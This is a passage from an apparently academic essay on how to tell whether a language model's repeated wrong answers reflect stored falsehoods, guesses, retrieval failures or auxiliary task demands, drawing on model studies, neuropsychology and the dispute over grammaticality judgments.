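With reasoning switched on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of maths and exam questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions at graduate level, *C* rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. The reasoning mode also makes fewer mistakes, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The increase appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

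So the same weights can give scattered errors in one mode and repeated errors in another. The simplest form of the inference is therefore wrong, because how often an error repeats depends on more than what the model has stored. The repeated errors could still be stored falsehoods, since reasoning might help a model retrieve them more reliably. Most of these questions also require working something out, and we do not know whether the effect is as large for plain facts such as who first played at the Boardwalk.

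### Changing the prompt as well

Sampling repeatedly from one prompt shows only how the model responds to that prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) vary the prompt instead. They test 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and always take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the answers don't depend on random sampling. Between trials they shuffle the options or the worked examples in the prompt or, for one set, paraphrase the text. They call it prompt multiplicity when these changes lead to different answers to the same question.

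For each question, they calculate the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer. They call the result prompt-agnostic if this probability is at least 0.8. With ten prompts and two competing answers, at least nine of the prompts must give the same answer.

A model's overall score can stay stable while many of its individual answers change. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, and shuffling the options hardly affected either score. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions, compared with only 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On TruthfulQA, most errors persisted despite changes in presentation, as we would expect if models had learned the misconceptions that the questions test for.

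One of their examples shows why even a prompt-agnostic error needs careful interpretation. Llama3-8B-Instruct has to choose a drug for a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. It picks tetracycline however the options are ordered, although tetracycline carries known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin does not. The model may have stored the falsehood that tetracycline is safe for pregnant women. But drugs of this class are a standard treatment for Lyme disease in other adults, so it may instead have stored that fact and failed to account for the pregnancy. The repeated answer is equally likely in both cases.

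*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how much the agreement between samples can depend on the order of the options. In 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Ding then shuffled the options for 48 questions. The content of the most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of the questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. A model that repeatedly chooses the same letter may therefore just favour that letter.

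Taking three samples from each of five prompts is therefore better than taking 15 from one. If the answers vary within each prompt, the model is probably guessing. If they are steady within each prompt but differ between prompts, something in the prompt determines the answer. Shuffling the options is a mild test, though, and an answer that stays the same under shuffling might still change when the question is reworded.

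### What else makes an answer return

Some researchers infer a false belief directly from a repeated wrong answer. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models predicted the effects of policies ten times for each case. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. The paper attributes these repeated mistakes to "stable but incorrect causal beliefs".

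A wrong answer that keeps coming back may reflect a false belief, but a general rule would produce the same pattern. One of the hardest cases was about the best-known study of fines at daycare centres, in which parents came late more often once they were fined for it. A model that has stored nothing about this study can still reason that fines discourage lateness, and it will reach the same wrong answer every time. The rule usually holds, and the model has no false belief about the study.

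Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found the same thing with word meanings. Contracts and manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it in one place. When three language models were given a passage without the definition, they often repeated the same wrong answer, based on the word's usual meaning. The information they had stored about the word was true, but they had no way to tell that the passage used it differently.

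Sometimes an answer marked wrong is correct. Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for a few GPQA questions, and reports one for which the key lists B but all four models tested chose D. Anyone who studies repeated errors should check the key first, because a model is very likely to repeat a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

To find out whether "the Smiths" is a stored falsehood or a default, we could ask the model the same question about invented clubs with plausible names, since it cannot have stored anything about them. Suppose the model gives the same answer in every sample for 90% of the falsehoods it is known to have stored and for 45% of the invented clubs. A repeated answer then has a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of a stored falsehood. If the figure for the invented clubs were 5%, the ratio would be 18. If the model answers "the Smiths" for most of the invented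 clubs, its answer about the Boardwalk is very weak evidence of a stored falsehood.

### Whether other models make the same mistake

If repeated errors come from popular misconceptions, different models should repeat the same ones, because much of their training data is the same public text. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is evidence against popular misconceptions as the main source of these errors.

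Other studies report much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of results, from 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had made them. Ding found that gpt-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong, about twice the rate expected from their preferences for particular answer letters.

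These results are compatible with the 9.6%, because the denominators differ. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues count every question on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama, a model five times larger, answered correctly. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 15% of those questions and gave Qwen's answer in 64% of these cases, the overlap would be 0.15 × 0.64, or 9.6%. We would need to know both percentages to tell how often the models share mistakes. The overlap also depends on which models we compare. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which counts all pairs of samples in which at least one model is wrong, reports overlaps from 2.1% to 46.5% for four pairs of models. Multiple-choice questions also raise the overlap, because they offer only a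 few wrong options.

Even a reliable figure for the overlap would not show whether an error is a stored falsehood. Two models can share a default answer or a preference for a letter without having stored anything false. One model can also store a falsehood that the other does not, perhaps because it confused two similar names in training. Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent errors open, but suggest that they may come from misconceptions in the training text or from biases acquired in later training. The low overlap makes misconceptions in the training text less likely as a general explanation, but it is not evidence that Qwen was guessing.

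## What the pattern of errors across related questions shows

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, we can ask other questions that depend on the same fact to help tell whether it has stored a false answer or is guessing. A model that has stored the wrong city as a writer's birthplace should also name that city's country and river when asked about where the writer was born. A model that is guessing has no stored error to cause these related mistakes.

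### A false birthplace and its consequences

Suppose that an invented novelist, Elsa Lindqvist, was born in Turku, Finland, and a model gives her birthplace as Gothenburg, Sweden. We ask each of the questions below in a new conversation, because a model with its first answer in context tends to stay consistent with it, even if that answer was a guess.

| Question | Guess | Stored falsehood | Retrieval failure |
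|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Lindqvist born? (reworded) | Various Swedish cities | Gothenburg | Turku in some wordings |
| In which country was she born? | Sweden, because of her name | Sweden | Finland, at least sometimes |
| Which river flows through her birthplace? | The river of whichever city comes up | The Göta älv | The Aura, at least sometimes |
| Was she born in Turku? | "Yes" about as often as for similar cities | No | Yes |

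The country question can reveal a retrieval failure, but it does little to distinguish a stored falsehood from a guess, because her name suggests Sweden anyway. If the model says "Sweden" 95% of the time with the falsehood stored and 90% of the time when guessing, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. The river question is better because other Swedish cities have other rivers. If the model says "the Göta älv" 80% of the time with the falsehood stored and 20% of the time when guessing, the ratio is 4. We also need to check that the model knows which river flows through Gothenburg, or its failure to name the river won't help us tell the two apart.

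A model can also draw inferences from a guess. If it places every unfamiliar Swedish writer in Gothenburg, it may infer the river from that guess without having stored anything about Lindqvist. As with the invented clubs, we can check for this by asking the same questions about Karin Dahlberg, a second novelist whom the training text never mentioned.

An error that does not spread is harder to interpret. Researchers can plant a false fact by editing a model's weights, and then ask about its consequences. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models could recall the planted facts but did very badly on questions that combined them with other facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also found that edits did not consistently change models' answers about related facts. Perhaps editing changes a model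 less deeply than ordinary training does, or perhaps the models are poor at combining facts. A planted sentence that changes only one answer is not a stored belief as defined here.

Suppose a model that has stored a falsehood names the river it implies only 30% of the time, while a model that is guessing names that river 5% of the time. Naming the river then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the stored falsehood. Failing to name it has a ratio of 0.74, which is only weak evidence against the stored falsehood.

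### Rules that predict the next mistake

A default such as "Swedish writers come from Gothenburg" is a faulty rule, and education researchers have long known how to look for such rules. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978) that many of children's arithmetic mistakes come from faithfully following a faulty procedure, not from carelessness. They called the fault in the procedure a bug.

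Suppose a child writes 63 − 28 = 45 instead of 35. The child may have a bug in their method. One bug that could produce this answer is subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which gives 8 − 3 = 5 and 6 − 2 = 4. Another is borrowing a ten for the right-hand column but forgetting to take it away from the left-hand one, which gives 13 − 8 = 5 and 6 − 2 = 4. To tell the two apart, we can set 62 − 28. The first bug gives 46, the second gives 44, and a child who just slipped the first time will probably write the correct answer, 34.

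Brown and Burton turned this into a game called BUGGY, in which a computer played a pupil with a bug and trainee teachers set it problems. A teacher who claimed to have found the bug had to answer new problems as the pupil would. This is a demanding test because a subtraction can go wrong in many ways. If a child with the first bug writes 46 nine times out of ten, and a child without it does so one time in fifty, the answer 46 has a likelihood ratio of 45 in favour of the bug. Correctly predicting only that the child will get the problem wrong would be much weaker evidence.

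A bug also predicts some correct answers. Both faulty procedures give 53 for 87 − 34, which needs no borrowing, so that answer is no evidence that the child can subtract.

Suppose a model places any unfamiliar writer in the second-largest city of the country that the writer's name suggests. It would then answer Gothenburg for Dahlberg and Bergen for an unknown novelist with a Norwegian name, and it would be right about unfamiliar writers who do come from those cities. If the model gives these answers, its answer about Lindqvist comes from the rule rather than from a stored falsehood about her, and correcting that one fact would leave the rule in place.

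### Lost words and inaccessible words

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem with patients who could no longer name things after brain damage. In 1979, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice distinguished patients who had lost their knowledge of a word's meaning (a storage deficit) from those who still had it but could not retrieve it reliably (an access deficit). Researchers came to associate four signs with this distinction.

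| Sign | Storage deficit | Access deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | The same items fail each time | Different items fail |
| A cue, such as the word's first sound | Seldom helps | Often helps |
| Word frequency | Common words survive much better | Frequency matters less |
| General and specific knowledge | General knowledge survives longer | General knowledge has no such advantage |

The fourth sign fits a theory in which a meaning consists of many features. Van Scherpenberg, Fieder and colleagues (2018) explain in *The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment* that someone who has lost the features that distinguish cats from dogs may call a cat a dog, and that if they lose more, only "animal" may be left. *Semantic dementia*, a clinical article on a disease that gradually destroys such knowledge, gives the example of a patient who says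 "instrument" for "harp". It adds that giving the first letter of a word, or a choice of three words, may help someone with Alzheimer's disease but not someone with semantic dementia.

Clinicians still combine these signs. *The semantic storage loss score* describes a test in which patients name 64 pictures. A patient who cannot name the ostrich hears the first two sounds of the word, "os", and later has to match the word to a picture. Someone who fails both with the cue and on the matching task has probably lost the concept, but someone who only fails to produce the name may still have it.

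In 1993, Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected to using such signs as a neutral way of classifying patients. They argued that any criterion of this kind depends on a theory of how people store and retrieve meanings, and they found the reported evidence for the distinction far from compelling. Without such a theory, we have no reason to expect an access deficit to be erratic, since it could block the same words every day.

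Later work supports the objection. In a study summarised by van Scherpenberg and colleagues, Gotts and Plaut simulated storage deficits by removing connections from an artificial network, and access deficits by raising the activation needed to reach its stored meanings. Storage damage produced consistent failures only when it was severe, so a patient with mild storage damage could fail on different items each time and look like someone with an access deficit. "Access" is also ambiguous. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* distinguishes between difficulty reaching meaning from a particular kind of input, such as speech, and poor control over what comes to mind.

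One patient can have both problems. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed on the same items in different tasks, as if they had lost their knowledge of those items. When the pictures appeared for only a fiftieth of a second, the patients also did much worse on items they still knew.

### Why hard items fail twice

The consistency criterion has a statistical problem as well. Suppose that a patient names half of the pictures correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, and that each attempt is independent. The patient has lost none of the words. Still, the chance of failing on a randomly chosen picture in both of two sessions is

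0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41.

If every picture were equally hard and the overall success rate were still 50%, the chance of the patient failing on a given picture in both sessions would be only 25%. When the patient has failed on a picture in the first session, the chance of failing on it again is 82%.

Researchers often measure consistency with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement between sessions and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Here the two sessions agree on 82% of the pictures, counting both successes and failures, and chance alone would give 50%, so κ is 0.64. By the usual labels this is "substantial" agreement. If we calculate κ separately for the easy and the hard pictures, it is 0 in both groups.

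Van Scherpenberg and colleagues tested ten people with the same disease, each on about 100 pictures in three sessions. The average κ was 0.55, lower than in the made-up case above. Earlier answers still helped to predict later ones after the researchers allowed for how common and familiar each word was, how early people learn it and several other properties. These measures of difficulty therefore cannot explain all of the consistency, though an unmeasured source of difficulty might explain some of what remains.

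The lowest κ, 0.25, came from a woman who answered slowly in the second session and ran into the ten-second time limit. An auxiliary factor like this can also make lost knowledge look inaccessible, because it adds failures unrelated to the word.

### Which criteria work for models

The consistency criterion works poorly for language models. A patient's condition fluctuates between sessions, but a model's weights do not, so its answers vary only because of sampling or changes in the prompt. A model that can recall the Oasis fact in only one direction may fail in the other direction every time, and by the original criterion that consistent failure would look like a missing fact.

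The frequency criterion is no more reliable. It treats a strong effect of frequency as a sign of lost knowledge, but Calderon and colleagues found that less popular facts were harder for models to recall even when the models had encoded them. Cues are still useful if we compare how much they help with the missed facts and with facts the model never learned. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* explains why this comparison is needed: when a cue fails, a person may have lost the word or may never have acquired it.

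The survival of general knowledge is the sign that transfers best to language models, because it predicts what a wrong answer should look like. A model with a damaged memory of Lindqvist's birthplace should tend to choose other Finnish cities. We would again need Dahlberg as a control. Rapp and Caramazza's objection still applies, because we can't tell whether such an answer reflects damaged storage or poor retrieval without a theory of how the model stores facts. With models, though, researchers can test that theory by controlling what the model learns.

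### Errors made with and without the knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted models' errors into those made without the relevant knowledge and those made despite having it. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B trivia and general-knowledge questions. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as lacking the knowledge if all six were wrong. They left out questions with a mix of right and wrong answers, which they considered harder to diagnose.

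They then took the questions a model knew the answers to and changed the prompt. One version told the model to be accurate, another imitated a rambling user, and a third contained typing errors and a story about a student named Bob who only needed to pass a test. With these prompts, the models got 4–14% of the questions wrong. When the prompt instead began with three questions and false answers, they got 11–24% wrong. Llama correctly answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear under the neutral prompt, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

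Difficulty alone does not seem to explain these errors, because it should make different models fail on the same questions. For questions that two models both knew, Simhi and colleagues divided the number on which both failed by the number on which at least one failed, and got values from 0.1 to 0.36. Two models that each failed at random on 10% of the questions would score about 0.05, and at 20% they would score 0.11. So the models share some weak points, but on most of the questions where at least one model failed, only one did.

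Next, the researchers added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. It corrected 9–51% of the errors made despite knowledge but at most 3.2% of the others. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), shifted the models' activations towards those that accompany correct answers. On the trivia questions, this corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of the others. We would expect this difference, because the shift does not supply answers that a model lacks.

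These results support the "knows" label better than the "lacks knowledge" label. A model without the knowledge is unlikely to answer an open question correctly six times, unless the right answer is also the obvious guess. But six wrong answers can come from a guess or a stored falsehood, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in *HACK*, or from a retrieval failure that affects every sample. Calderon and colleagues estimate that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 have encoded 95–98% of the facts in their test but cannot directly recall 26–34% of them, which suggests that such retrieval failures could be common.

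The low temperature makes this worse. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the model gives a one-token wrong answer 60% of the time, the right one 30% and a third answer 10%. In the six-answer test, it would still have a 34% chance of getting every answer wrong and being labelled as lacking the knowledge. The low temperature also helps explain why only 3–5% of questions fell in the middle, although the researchers report that other settings gave similar labels.

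A later definition has the opposite weakness. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a semantic illusion if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly. The name comes from a puzzle in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. Since a correct answer to the same question is enough, one lucky guess could make all the model's wrong guesses at that question count as illusions, unless "can answer" requires more than an occasional success.

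Asking about consequences would help divide the errors that Simhi and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. We could also test the polar bear case this way, by keeping the prompt that produces "Arctic fox" and asking, in a new conversation, what Greenland's national animal mainly hunts. If the model says "seals", the error probably arose while it was producing the name and did not affect the rest of what it had stored.

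### Facts stored too imprecisely to recall

So far we have assumed that a model either has a fact or lacks it. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) describes a third possibility, in which a model saw a fact in training but did not have enough memory to store it accurately.

They imagine *N* questions, each with one of *K* equally likely answers that have no pattern to them. A learner sees the answers to *M* of the questions, keeps at most *B* bits of information about them, and then has to answer a question drawn at random from all *N*. They prove that its error rate *E* satisfies

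*E* ≥ (*M*/*N*) δ\*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*)(1 − 1/*K*).

The second term covers questions the learner never saw, on which it can only guess. The first covers those it did see. δ\*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate with *r* bits for each fact, and we find it by solving

log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1) = *r*

for the error rate *D*, where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). If *r* is at least log₂ *K*, the learner can store every fact perfectly and δ\* is zero.

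With ten possible answers, one fact takes about 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. A learner with that much memory can get as few as about 1% wrong of the 50 facts it has seen. With 500 facts, it has only 0.32 bits for each and gets at least 65% wrong, and with 2,000 it gets at least 79% wrong. But if there are *N* = 5,000 questions in total, the lowest possible error over all of them falls slightly, from 89% with 50 facts to 86% with 2,000, because the learner has seen more of the answers. An overall score would therefore hide the decline in its memory for the facts it saw.

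At 500 facts, the learner could store 48 perfectly and guess the other 452, which would get about 93 right. The best possible method gets about 174 right. It uses 2¹⁶⁰ complete answer sheets, all filled in at random beforehand, and the learner stores only the number of the sheet that best matches the 500 facts. There are so many sheets that the best one will match about that many facts.

Every sheet has a definite answer to every question, including those it gets wrong. A learner that worked this way would repeat its wrong answers and could draw conclusions from them, so it would pass our tests for a stored falsehood. But nobody taught it the falsehood, and its training text need not contain any false sentences. If we told it its answer was wrong and let it choose again, it would be right only one time in nine, because the sheet gives no reason to prefer any of the nine remaining answers.

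Wang and colleagues tested whether memory limits have similar effects in real models, which have no answer sheet. They trained Qwen3-8B on random pairings of invented names and digits, changing only a small set of added weights, and varied the number of pairings and the number of added weights. Errors on the pairings it had seen rose as the list grew, but with more added weights the list could be longer before errors rose. On names it had never seen, a related model's error rate stayed close to the 90% expected from guessing. Errors also rose later when several questions depended on one underlying fact, as we would expect if the model stored that fact once and worked out the rest.

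This is good evidence that a model can be trained on a fact and still fail to retain it reliably, but weaker evidence for the exact theory. The number of added weights is only a rough measure of bits of memory, as Wang and colleagues say, and new facts can interfere with old ones during training. We also don't know how close ordinary models are to their limits for ordinary facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model has far less room for random facts than its number of weights suggests, because more regular knowledge takes up much of its capacity.

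One of their results makes the division between lost and inaccessible knowledge harder to apply. As the list of pairings grew, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B began to fail on reworded questions before it failed on direct ones, so for a time it answered some direct questions correctly and got their paraphrases wrong. The paraphrases failed because of the number of facts competing for space, and the better repair might be more memory or more training on the fact. But someone who saw only the answers would diagnose a retrieval failure, since the model gives the right answer when the question is easier.

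Ordinary facts can also survive in part, which the theory leaves out because it treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. Suppose there are 16 plausible birthplaces for Lindqvist, and the model has retained only that she came from one of four Finnish cities (Turku, Helsinki, Oulu or Vaasa). It then has two of the four bits needed to identify the city, and it will name the right city a quarter of the time and the right country every time. If we supply the first letter, T, it can also name Turku every time, just like a model that had stored the city but could not retrieve it. If the only other candidates starting with T are Trondheim and Tromsø, a model that knew nothing about her would be right a third of the time with the same hint.

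The cue shows that the model has stored something about Lindqvist, but the name "Turku" came partly from its memory and partly from the cue. If we have to say either that the model knew or that it did not, our answer will depend on how much help we give it.

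## Removing demands unrelated to the knowledge tested

Giving a model the first letter of "Turku" reveals part of the answer, but we can make some questions easier without revealing anything. Suppose we ask a model which country each of 200 novelists was born in, and tell it to reply with that country's telephone dialling code. The model may know that one of the novelists, Lindqvist, was born in Finland without knowing that Finland's code is 358. Letting it reply with the country's name instead removes the need to know the code, and tells it nothing about where she was born.

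The dialling code is an auxiliary task demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, take this idea from developmental psychology and informally describe such a demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf, who count these demands as one of three kinds of auxiliary factor, give two conditions. The demand must lower performance, and we must be able to specify the competence without it. The dialling code meets the second condition because we can say what it is to know a novelist's country of birth without mentioning telephones. To test the first, we remove the dialling code and see whether the model does better.

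A task can also become easier because it requires less of the competence being tested. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the problems harder, but handling them is part of arithmetic. If a model can multiply small numbers but not large ones, its failure shows a limit to its arithmetic and can't be blamed on an unrelated demand. Putting the problems in a story, as Hu and Frank point out, does add a demand that isn't part of arithmetic.

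The second condition depends on which competence we choose to test. Someone who needs a model to fill in telephone forms would count the dialling codes as part of that competence.

### Why recovery needs a comparison

Suppose a model identifies 40% of novelists' countries correctly when it must answer with dialling codes, and 75% when it can write the countries' names. Some of the additional correct answers may be guesses based on the novelists' names, because having to answer in codes can hide correct guesses as well as knowledge.

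As with cues, we need a second set of novelists whom the model cannot know, such as people who first appeared in print after its training text ends. They should come from the same mix of countries, and their names should give away as much. If accuracy on this set rises from 40% to 70%, we can calculate

hidden knowledge = gain on items the model should know − gain on matched items it cannot know
= (75 − 40) − (70 − 40)
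= 5 percentage points.

Removing the dialling codes helped a great deal, so they were an auxiliary demand. But we would expect a model that was guessing to get 30 of the 35 points, so only 5 points count as evidence of hidden knowledge.

Even those 5 points could be due to chance. With 200 novelists in each set, and assuming the model still answers correctly every question it got right before, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so the true difference could easily be anywhere from −4 to 14 points. We would need about 700 novelists in each set for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error.

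The formula measures only the knowledge that the demand kept the model from showing. A model that scores 80% on the familiar novelists and 40% on the others clearly knows many of the birthplaces, even if removing the codes adds the same 5 points to both scores. The two scores should also be similar before the codes are removed, because a score near 100% has little room to rise.

### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

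Much of the research on auxiliary demands concerns grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing a model's grammar. We can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" or "is" has the higher probability of coming next. Or we can put the same words inside a question and ask the model which word is most likely to follow. Answering the question also requires the model to report on its own predictions.

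Hu and Levy tested six models, from a version of Flan-T5 with 80 million weights to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models predicted the last word of 606 texts, then chose the more plausible ending for 395 sentences, such as "arrow" or "interview" for "The archer released the". They also judged the grammar of 735 pairs of sentences, first one sentence at a time and then both together. For each task, Hu and Levy compared probabilities measured directly from the models with the models' answers to three differently worded questions.

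The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. One of the few exceptions was the smallest model, which predicted last words better when Hu and Levy phrased the task as an instruction. The further a task and its wording departed from plain word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned the grammar even if it answers questions about sentences poorly.

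Some of the direct method's advantage comes from the experiment's design. These models learned by predicting words, so a direct test of word prediction is bound to suit them. Also, when the models were asked to judge one sentence at a time, the direct method still compared two. Showing both sentences in the question removed that difference and improved the answers of every model that was above chance, but the direct probabilities were generally still more accurate.

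The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the whole approach, arguing that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because the model always computes the same probabilities from the same text and more time would not help it. Hu and Levy answer that the probabilities a model gives to sentences can contain information that is missing from its answers to questions. They also point out that models can correct some errors when given examples or when they write out their reasoning first.

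Hu and Frank asked whether auxiliary demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, all trained only to continue text. For grammar and word prediction, they again compared probabilities read directly from the model with its answers to a question. For number patterns and trick problems, they compared choosing from a list with writing an answer. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but most people think of $3 first.

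Hu and Frank measured each gap in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), except in word prediction, where they compared log probabilities. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about the same size as a rise from 90% to 96%. The gap between the easier and the harder format shrank as models grew for number patterns (*p* = 0.009), grammar (*p* = 0.046) and word prediction (*p* = 0.005). It did not shrink significantly for the trick problems, where larger models strongly favoured the intuitive wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and found that it showed both abilities earlier in the easier format.

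Their main results include no items that the models could not know. This matters for the number patterns, because guessing alone can make the gap between formats shrink as models improve. With eight options, a model that can't recognize the patterns at all might write the right answer 1% of the time but pick it from the list 12.5% of the time, a gap of 2.65 in log odds. A better model that solves 60% of the problems and guesses the rest would score 60% when writing the answer and 65% when picking it, a gap of only 0.21. The gap shrinks even though neither model has any hidden ability. This objection doesn't apply to the grammar result, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right in either format, but that result is also the least certain of the three.

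### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical. The models answered yes too often, were worse than 80 people at recognising ungrammatical sentences, and frequently changed their answers when asked again.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, blamed the models' wrong answers on the question, which also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second version that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two the models gave a higher probability. The models were right all or nearly all of the time on every type of sentence except those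 with clauses nested inside one another, on which people also scored only 47.1%.

This excuse had independent support. Hu and Levy had already found, using other sentences, that asking models questions understates what they have learned. The probabilities also predicted people's judgments, although nobody had built that relationship into them. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models tested. The excuse would have failed if the models had scored 50% on the pairs, or if their probabilities had been unrelated to people's judgments.

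Hu and colleagues then repeated the original test with the exact instructions people had received, which asked for one of two letters. The bias towards yes disappeared in three of the four models. But the two older models still scored near chance, so the open-ended reply format explains some of the bias and little of the inaccuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, by Dentella and colleagues' own marking. However, the sentences had been online for some time and may have been in those models' training text.

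In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that their critics had held people and models to different standards. People had judged each sentence by itself, while the models only had to rank two. They reasoned that if probability measures grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. The same team later ran this test on the probabilities from Hu and Frank's 13 models and got between 55% and 61%.

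Even a model with a perfect command of grammar could produce these figures, because length and rare words also lower a sentence's probability. For example, a test might contain ten pairs of sentences, each pair much longer than the last. In each pair, the bad sentence might be slightly less probable than the good one, but more probable than either sentence in the next pair. The model would then rank all ten pairs correctly, but the best probability cut-off would classify only 11 of the 20 sentences (55%) correctly.

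Leivada and colleagues also argue that grammatical sentences may be more probable simply because people write more of them. A model that only tracked which words often appear side by side would do well on many pairs. But after "The keys to the cabinet", it should rate "is" as more probable than "are", because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". Pairs like this one are the best test of their explanation.

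The rest of the disagreement is about which competence to test, so the two teams' results can both be correct. If the competence is distinguishing a grammatical sentence from a matched ungrammatical one, then answering questions about grammar is an auxiliary demand, as Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank. If it is judging a sentence on its own, as people do, then that judgment is what is being tested, and the older models were bad at it.

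The models in this dispute are old, and later ones do better on the question. Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu found that GPT-4o can match the judgments of either ordinary speakers or experts, depending on how the prompt frames the task. Researchers therefore have to choose the framing before seeing the results, or they could get whichever answer they wanted. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) registered their plan in advance and had ChatGPT judge 148 grammatical phenomena in three ways, by rating sentences against a reference sentence, rating them on a seven-point scale and choosing the better of two. This design is useful for models whose makers do not release probabilities.

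### People with training and models without it

An unfair comparison can also favour people. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. People did better, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no introduction.

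Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts. The models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. His explanation meets most of our conditions for excusing a failure. Anyone could see the difference in preparation from Lakretz and colleagues' procedure, without looking at the models' mistakes, and the explanation would have been wrong if the examples had not improved the models' results.

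We can still ask whether the examples explained the task or taught the models some grammar. We could find out by using examples with no nested clauses, which would show what kind of answer to give but not how to handle the hard cases. The people may also have learned something from their practice.

### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people say *ijkm*. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most problems of this kind, and concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

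Perhaps GPT-3's training text included similar puzzles. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested this by shuffling the alphabet and showing the new order in the prompt. They expected that a model with a general ability would do about as well in any alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most of the shuffled puzzles. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had used the same logic for a wide range of tasks and found that models usually did worse under unfamiliar rules but still better than chance.

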